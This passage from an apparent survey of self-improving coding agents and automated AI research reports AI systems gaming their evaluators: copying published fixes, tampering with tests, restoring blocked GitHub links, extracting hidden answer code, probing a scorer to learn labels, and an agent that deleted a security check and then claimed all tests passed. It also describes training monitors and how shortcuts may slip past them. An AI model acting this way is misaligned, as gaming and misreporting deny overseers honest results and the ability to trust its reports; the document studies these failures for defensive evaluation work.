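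In one generation, for example, one copy's command tool reported whether a command had failed but hung when the output was very long. Another copy's tool handled long output but did not report failures. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test output and the correct failure code.

The checks are simple automated evaluators, and the language model that compares the edits acts as a learned evaluator, so "evaluation-free" means only that no benchmark score guides the search. Without the checks, the final agents averaged 52.0% across three benchmarks, worse than the starting agent's 62.7%.

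Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with DGM and HGM, using the same starting agent and model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DGM and HGM used scores from 60 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, to guide their searches. None of the systems used the other two benchmarks until its search was over. The results are averages of three runs.

| | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
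| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Benchmark tests during the search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The starting agent already beat the best DGM agent of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, mainly because it used a newer model, although the two scores come from different selections of tasks. More importantly, DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the benchmark that guided them and almost nothing on the others. This conflicts with the 2025 result, in which DGM's gains on SWE-bench transferred well to Polyglot. ELITE's gains show that the agents still had room to improve on the other benchmarks, so DGM and HGM probably adapted to the 60 tasks they used.

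ELITE's advantage on the transfer tests is modest, at about five tasks out of 50 on SWE-bench Verified and three out of 50 on Polyglot. Results with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, showed a similar pattern, but DGM and HGM were each run only once with that model. The three systems also had different search budgets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the scores.

A variant of ELITE gives a more direct comparison. Like ELITE, it made seven copies in each generation, but it tested them on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the highest scorer instead of combining edits. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. Selecting by score thus helped on SWE-bench Pro, which supplied the scores, and seemed to hurt on the other two benchmarks, though this variant was run only once.

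Benchmark tests are still the only evidence that ELITE's agents improved. When Ren and colleagues later tested the successive versions from one run, the score had risen from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted updates, but two of the updates had lowered it. ELITE could not have detected these drops because it checks only that a new version works. It also keeps no archive of alternative lineages to return to. Testing the final agent on all three sets of tasks takes 160 task runs, a fifth of the number HGM used during its search.

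## Qwen's coding models: test suites as training rewards

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors use test results to choose between versions of an agent, but leave the agent's language model unchanged. Alibaba's Qwen Team uses test results to retrain the language model itself by reinforcement learning, much as Ma and colleagues used results from proof checkers. The team also trains on user feedback and on assessments by agents that try out finished software, but the reward comes from tests when the task is to repair an existing project.

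### How a test result changes the weights

A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and its weights set the probability of each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole attempt, which may contain dozens of commands and edits. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times. Attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and the weights θ then change by

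Δθ = η × Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ)

where π(yᵢ) is the probability of attempt yᵢ, r̄ is the average reward and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ) is the direction that makes attempt i more likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, so r̄ is 0.25. Each passing attempt gets a multiplier of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each failing one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. If one of the passing attempts copied the published fix from the internet, training reinforces the copying as much as the honest repair. If overly strict tests rejected a correct attempt, training discourages that approach. *LEGO-RL* (2026) points out that crashes in the test environment also corrupt the reward. If all eight attempts fail, every multiplier is zero, the problem Ma and colleagues addressed with partial credit.

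When test results are used as training rewards, an evaluator's mistake changes the model's behavior and can affect its work on any other task, so the effect is wider than letting one bad program into an archive.

Shortcuts can also spread suddenly. Say that a model takes a shortcut with probability q, that the shortcut passes the tests with probability s, and that honest work passes with probability h. The average update then changes the log-odds of taking the shortcut in proportion to

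q(1 − q)(s − h)

If s is 0.9 and h is 0.4, this is about 0.005 when the model takes the shortcut 1% of the time and 0.125, or 25 times as much, when it takes the shortcut half the time. A shortcut can therefore stay rare for much of a training run and then quickly become dominant.

### From a pull request to a reward

Training needs a very large number of tasks with tests. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen Team makes them from pull requests, which are proposed changes to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many pull requests respond to a written report of a problem, called an issue, and include a fix and new tests. For example, an issue might report that a calendar program rejects 29 February, and the pull request might correct the program and add a test for that date.

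A language model splits each pull request into the fix and the tests, and discards it if there are no tests. An agent then rebuilds the old version of the project in a container, a packaged environment with all the software the project needs. The agent also writes a script that runs the tests and reports a pass or a fail. It must report a fail on the old code and a pass on the fixed code. If it doesn't, the agent can revise it, for up to 100 turns. In a held-out sample, revision raised the share of pull requests the agent turned into working tasks from 82.6% to 94%.

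The agent that builds these evaluators sometimes cheats too. For example, a script that only searches the code for the text of the fix would fail before the fix and pass after it without running the program. Another language-model check therefore reads each script and rejects such tricks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that met the before-and-after condition for 85.0% of 320 pull requests, but only 77.8% also passed this check. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) similarly warns that careless construction lets in environments that never run the intended tests.

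The pipeline started with 33.3 million pull requests and produced 807,693 tasks from 52,960 projects. Training with the tasks' pass-or-fail test results as rewards raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of code repairs in several programming languages.

The before-and-after condition guarantees that the tests reject one wrong program and accept one right one, but not that they will correctly judge the thousands of others a model will write during training.

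### Unclear instructions and mismatched tests

*The Verification Horizon* describes a learned evaluator that judges the tasks themselves. This quality judge is an agent that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. It then decides whether the instructions are clear enough to attempt the task and whether the tests match the instructions.

Some instructions leave out information that a model needs. One consists of the words "do-while loop", but its tests also cover two operators that it never mentions. Another refers the reader to a private Slack channel. In other tasks, the instructions are clear but the tests check something else. One task is to repair a package that fails to load when an optional component is missing, but its tests check plasma physics calculations, so a model could fix the loading problem without affecting its reward.

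The Qwen Team compared the judge's labels with human labels. When the judge could consult examples and the original fix, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.8% for identifying clear instructions and 81.2% for identifying matching tests. Its precision on matching tests was only 75.9%, so about a quarter of the tasks it labeled as matched were not, and the filter leaves these in place.

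Even so, the filter seems to help. The team trained a Qwen-Turbo model with and without it, and the filtered run did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be low-quality, so a developer who kept them because they looked difficult would risk keeping broken ones.

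### Which shortcuts raised the pass rate

Even when a task is sound, a model can still be rewarded for using a bad method, because the tests check only the finished code. The Qwen Team looked for suspicious behavior in Qwen-Turbo's recorded attempts at its training tasks. It had already hardened the environment by removing later changes from each project's history and turning off network access for tasks that did not need it. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed.

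| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Difference from overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% | −3.4 points |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% | −12.7 |
| Changing the test setup | 8.3% | 41.5% | −18.5 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | −8.4 |
| Reasoning about how the evaluator works | 8.8% | 56.4% | −3.6 |
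| Looking up information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% | +1.7 |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | +12.4 |

Tampering with the tests or their setup was associated with a lower pass rate, while retrieving an existing solution was associated with a higher one. The team takes this as a sign that hardening the environment had removed much of the advantage of the known exploits.

This is plausible, but the table can't establish it, because it compares attempts at different tasks, while training responds to differences between attempts at the same task. Agents may tamper mostly when a task is hard and honest work has failed. Tampering could then improve their chances of passing and still have a low pass rate. The same effect could hide some of the benefit of retrieving solutions.

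Retrieval was also rare, accounting for only about 5% of passing attempts. But the formula for shortcuts implies that further training can make a rare behavior common if it passes more often than honest attempts do.

### Monitoring behavior during training

The Qwen Team had already tried to block retrieval. According to its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (March 2026), removing a project's links to GitHub worked until the later stages of training, when agents began to restore the links or download the project again. The agents needed the network to install software and read documentation, so the team could not disconnect them. Instead, it blocked any command that contained both a project's address and a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`. After inspecting attempts by hand, the team reported that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated".

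Three months later, *The Verification Horizon* described a broader defense and argued that any fixed defense would eventually fail. A monitor checks the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edits, against a list of known shortcuts, such as searching for the original pull request. If it finds one, the training software penalizes the tokens involved. Periodically, another agent reviews recent attempts, especially ones that passed, and adds any new recurring shortcuts to the list.

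To measure the monitor's effect, the team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without it and tested both versions on three benchmarks. A pass is "clean" if the monitor found no shortcut and "hacked" if it did. In each cell, the first figure is for training without the monitor and the second is for training with it.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
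| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The monitor nearly eliminated the shortcuts it could detect. The paper's introduction also credits the quality judge for these averages, but the comparison tests only the monitor. The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that used more shortcuts.

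The 20-point rise in clean passes does not show that the monitored model could solve 20 points more of the tasks, because the other model may have been able to solve many of the tasks on which it cheated. Training against the monitor may also have taught the model shortcuts that the monitor misses. Passes that used these shortcuts would count as clean, since the same monitor was used for both the penalty and the final measurement. Running both models without access to outside solutions would be a better test.

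Other developers use similar safeguards. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that training with them on about 6,000 examples raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%.

### Audits of SWE-bench

The benchmarks in these comparisons also come from pull requests, and OpenAI found that many of their tests were faulty. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs, rather than a random sample, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

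They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not. One task is to make the programming tool pylint show type information in its diagrams, but the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features beyond those described. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

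The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because tasks that models often fail are more likely to be broken. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 tasks outside the sample may include more. If those 82 were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the best score at the time.

Some models could pass flawed tests because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. It recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro.

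In July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to screen all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the filter flagged 286 for closer review. Investigator agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so these figures exclude any broken tasks the filter missed. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

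The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. This is partly because some tests accepted incomplete solutions and partly because of cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

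### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

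| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the model no credit for tasks it might have completed honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

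The choice also changes the model's rank. By METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. By either of the other rules, its estimate is far above the 16 hours that METR gave as a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview. But only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so estimates in this range are unreliable in any case. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

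The same choice reverses the result of Qwen's monitoring experiment. The monitored model scores 61%, while the unmonitored model scores 40% if cheating counts as failure and 69% if it counts as success. Discarding the flagged attempts gives about 61% for the monitored model and 65% for the unmonitored model, although the tasks that remain may be easier for the unmonitored model.

### SpecGuard

Developers could avoid some of these problems by finding broken tasks before any model attempts them. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for tasks whose description and tests contradict each other. Such tasks encourage cheating and can cause damage. In one example, an agent deleted a security measure that the description had asked it to keep, because a corrupted test would otherwise fail. It then reported that all the tests had passed.

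SpecGuard uses three language-model agents. The first reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behavior as a small program in Lean. The second translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right. The third connects the two, so that the program runs on each test's input and its output can be compared with what the test expects. If an output differs, Lean can prove that any program with the intended behavior fails that test. The proof is reliable only if the translations are accurate. When the researchers checked 60 of them by hand, they found 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 wrong.

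The main experiment used 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the task descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol served as all three agents. The baseline was the same model judging each task directly, by majority vote over five judgments.

| | SpecGuard | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions declared fine | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Contradictions left undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| Unaltered tasks declared contradictory | 6.0% | 2.3% |

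SpecGuard detected the remaining 57.0% of the contradictions and had a Lean proof for most of them. Some of the 6.0% may not be false alarms, since OpenAI's audit found that unaltered SWE-bench tasks can be broken too.

Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard as a check before an agent starts work, and did not train a model on the tasks it approved. But it could suit training well, because a developer with 800,000 tasks would still have plenty after losing some good ones. Rejecting the undecided tasks as well would catch about 92% of the contradictions, but would also remove about 24% of the unaltered tasks. Checking all the *SWE-Universe* tasks would cost about $210,000, at SpecGuard's average of $0.26 per task.

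Real contradictions seem to be harder to detect than artificial ones. Of 22 contradictions from recent GitHub projects, SpecGuard detected nine, missed one and left twelve undecided. Many of the flaws that OpenAI found are not contradictions. In the pylint task, the tests reject correct programs that don't use the name `get_annotation`. A program that does use it satisfies both the description and the tests, so there is no contradiction for Lean to prove.

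## Automated AI researchers: training runs as evaluators

To find out whether a new learning rate or a new mix of training data will produce a better model, researchers usually train a model with the change and measure the result. Automated AI researchers are agents that run this loop themselves, so their evaluator is a training run followed by a score. A test suite can check a repaired program in minutes, but it can't be used to measure whether a training change improves a model.

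### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. It gives a coding agent a script of about 630 lines that trains a small language model on one GPU. The agent edits the script, trains a model for five minutes and measures its loss on validation text held out from training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries another edit. Anthropic's speed-up task only rewards faster code, but autoresearch also lets the agent redesign the model.

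The fixed time limit makes such changes comparable, as the blog techntrek (2026) explains. Without it, the agent could lower the loss just by training the model for longer. The agent also can't change the code that loads the data or computes the score. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

Autoresearch measures loss in bits per byte,

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token)

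where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and B is the length of the text in bytes. Loss per token would be misleading if the agent changed the size of the model's vocabulary. Suppose one model has a loss of 4 bits on tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 4.5 bits on tokens that average 5 bytes. The second looks worse per token, but its loss is 0.9 bits per byte and the first model's is 1.0.

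Karpathy left the agent running for about two days. Verdent, citing VentureBeat, reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements that worked together. Mentat's *autoresearch* describes them as small changes to the architecture and a corrected optimizer setting.

An improvement in a five-minute run may not hold in a longer one. Suppose that after t minutes of training, version A has a loss of 0.90 + 0.50/t and version B has a loss of 0.95 + 0.20/t. After five minutes, B has the lower loss, 0.99 against A's 1.00. A overtakes B after six minutes, and after two hours A's loss is 0.904 and B's is 0.952. A loop that stops every run at five minutes would keep B. The winner can also depend on the hardware, because a faster GPU fits more training into the same five minutes. Starlog warns that results from different GPUs are therefore not comparable.

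Together, Karpathy's 20 changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is good evidence that the combination works in runs longer than five minutes, though it doesn't show which changes contributed. It also provides little evidence about the largest models, which train for weeks on thousands of chips.

### Selection noise

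Two training runs of the same script can give different scores because each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the model's initial weights and often the order of its training data. A loop that keeps the run with the best score will therefore tend to keep lucky runs.

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect, and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score will be about 2.5σ better than the true value. This is the best-of-N formula with a correlation of zero. If σ is 0.002 bits per byte, the agent will seem to have found an improvement of 0.005.

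A loop that keeps or reverts each change in turn will accept several useless ones along the way. Change number k beats the starting score and all the earlier changes with probability 1/(k + 1), so the expected number that the loop keeps is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

For 700 useless changes, the sum is about 6, so noise could explain some of Karpathy's 20 improvements but is unlikely to explain all of them.

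Lucky scores also make the loop reject good changes. After those 100 useless changes, the score to beat is about 2.5σ better than the script's true average. The loop then accepts a change that improves the script by σ only about 7% of the time, because noise has to improve the score by another 1.5σ.

One remedy is to run every change with several seeds and average the scores. Averaging n runs reduces the standard deviation to σ/√n. With four seeds, the best of 100 useless changes appears only 1.25σ better, but the search takes 400 runs instead of 100.

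A fresh confirmation run is cheaper. The agent tries each change once, then retrains both the winner and the original script with, say, four new seeds each. This takes 108 runs in all. If the winning change is useless, the expected difference between the two averages is zero, with a standard error of

σ × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.71σ

A real gain of 2.5σ would stand out, while a lucky one would usually disappear. The agent must leave the original winning score out of the average, because including it would add back 0.5σ of luck. It also shouldn't confirm ten finalists with one run each and report the best, since the best of ten useless changes would still look about 1.5σ better.

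Neither remedy detects a change that suits only the particular validation text the loop keeps using. That takes a held-out test on different text.

### A-Evolve-Training

In autoresearch, eight confirmation runs take 40 minutes, but repeating runs is much less practical when each one trains a large model. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He et al., 2026) describes an Amazon system that searched directly on a 30-billion-parameter model, so its results did not have to transfer from a small one. Each trial took hours or days, and the whole search took several weeks.

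The system worked on post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same human-checked training code. One ran it unchanged to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes. Another agent then compared the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round.

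The goal was to do well in an NVIDIA competition on logic puzzles. The agents measured progress on an internal test, while the competition's public leaderboard provided an outside score.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The two scores rose together until round 3, when the agents found ways to do much better on the internal test's equation puzzles. The internal score rose by 0.09, but the leaderboard score by only 0.01. When an agent gave equation puzzles less weight in training, its internal score on them fell but its leaderboard score did not. In round 4, the system therefore looked for changes that would raise the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one.

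The system worked out which puzzles were misleading it, but people had already told it how to respond. Its instructions, which it could not edit, were to give the leaderboard priority and treat any gap between the two scores as a warning sign. Shi and colleagues present the reversal as a discovery by the system, but without an outside score it would have had no reason to doubt the 0.93.

The final score of 0.86 put the model 8th of roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, behind the top human entry's 0.87. The system consulted the leaderboard after every round, so the leaderboard was part of the search and not a true held-out test. Shi and colleagues ran the search only once, and by round 2 random variation was large enough to make small internal gains unreliable. The last gain of 0.01 could easily be luck, but the rise of 0.06 over the whole search is more convincing.

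### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic has used similar agents for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, published by Anthropic in April 2026) describes an experiment on a problem that may arise when AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them. In the experiment, a weak model stands in for the human supervisors and labels training data for a stronger model. The question is how to train the strong model to outperform the weak one without access to the correct labels.

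The score is the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75.

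The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, probably several times as long as the two people, and they could also invent methods. The comparison therefore shows what $18,000 of automated search can add, but not that an agent does better research than a person in the same number of hours.

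The agents also exploited the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions to the evaluator as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. An agent could learn the correct answer to a question by changing its prediction for that question and seeing whether the score rose or fell. Agents did this for the five test questions they were least sure about. They also trained models with many random seeds, picked the best, and used it to train the next generation, which builds selection noise into the method. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours.

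Two other tasks were too easy to exploit, so the team did not use them for the search. In mathematics, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In programming, they ran the code they were supposed to judge. The mathematical shortcut works without the weak teacher or the strong model's abilities, and such shortcuts also worked on the team's harder test questions. A held-out test can miss a shortcut if the same pattern occurs in the held-out data.

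Wen and colleagues then tested whether methods from the chatbot task worked elsewhere. The best method worked in both mathematics and programming. Another worked in mathematics but failed in programming, where it relied on guesses the strong model could not make well. The team tried a third method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chatbot task, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The team suspects that the method did not get good enough initial guesses from the larger model and that a better setup might work. So far, there is no evidence that the near-perfect PGR on small models carries over to production.

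### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), closed some of these loopholes. It had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests, in small open models. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer discover correct answers by changing one prediction at a time.

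For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, and took the geometric mean. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 0% on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easy benchmarks. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

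The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains persisted when the team applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. On nearly every failure, the methods also reduced bad behavior in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in conversations of up to five turns. The team had not used Petri to choose the methods. These results make it unlikely that the gains were just luck or overfitting.

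The comparison with people is much weaker evidence. The team asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal, then implemented the proposals. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that people worked on. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts. By the calculation above, the best of 150 equally good methods would appear about 2.6σ better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

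The comparison with people also depends on which human result is used. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human proposal closed more than 60%.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In the other attempts, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only the resubmissions worked, and just one reached the top three for its failure. The monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed tricks that the model does not recognize as cheating.

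In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This time Petri also guided the search, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

All of this work depended on existing benchmarks, and agents can't reduce a failure that nobody knows how to measure. The study also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no clear score, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice.

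### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions that have no score. They took the questions from two unpublished NeurIPS conference submissions, gave each to an agent, and had original authors grade the results, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

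One question was about how language models adopt and change personas, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, and internet access.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Each agent started with reasonable ideas, similar to those in the original papers, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

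Automated reviewers caught many of the problems. Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. In fifteen rounds of revision, the separate reviewer never recommended acceptance. It objected that the persona traits were "hand-picked", and that six hand-designed statistics failing did not show that every statistic would fail. The human graders made the same two criticisms.

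The agents mostly responded to the reviews by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They sometimes ran stronger experiments, and one of these overturned the persona paper's main claim, but neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. The reviews listed serious flaws next to minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. When the reviewers disagreed, the agents paid too much attention to the most lenient one. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

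These reviews are weak evidence that automated reviewers can judge research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing for false negatives would require good papers as well.

The study is also small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the scaffold is less likely to be the cause. Newer models might do better.

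### TasteVal

The shadow evaluations suggest that agents are better at running experiments than at choosing them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separately measures part of the ability to choose experiments. It tests how well a model designs a series of experiments on a given problem and learns from the results, a skill it calls experimental taste.

TasteVal has eight tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful prompts. The model under test only describes experiments and reads the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model gets no credit for being a better programmer. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

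The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours, to reach the same score

The comparison uses the worse of the two final scores. If a model takes 20 hours to match the expert's score at 40 hours, its multiplier is 2. If the expert takes 10 hours to match the model's score at 40 hours, the multiplier is 0.25.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differ greatly between tasks. The average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123, including salary, for a human expert.

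The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. Final scores improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress within an attempt usually slows. When an expert gains little in the last 20 hours, a model that is only slightly better can match the expert's final score in half the time.

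TasteVal also found that models still handle selection noise badly. In their first experiment, the best human experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and they later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

The tasks provide a reliable score, usually within ten minutes, which most research does not. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The lower figure also probably understates the model's ability, because the human baseline still came from experts who could see their scores.

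Success on TasteVal also doesn't require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human submissions, so the result is as much evidence about the tasks as about the models.

TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing that by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. Even a perfect score would only show that a model shares the researchers' preferences, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

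## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: improving the evaluator with the agent

A self-improvement loop can score an agent that reviews papers or grades proofs against past human decisions, since conferences have accepted or rejected many thousands of papers and people have graded many olympiad proofs. It can't score an agent that writes papers or proofs this way, because nobody has judged the new work yet. Lean can check a new proof only after a person or a model has translated it into Lean's language, which AlphaProof could not always do. The loop therefore needs a learned evaluator to improve a writing agent without waiting for people to judge each output.

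### Biases of learned evaluators

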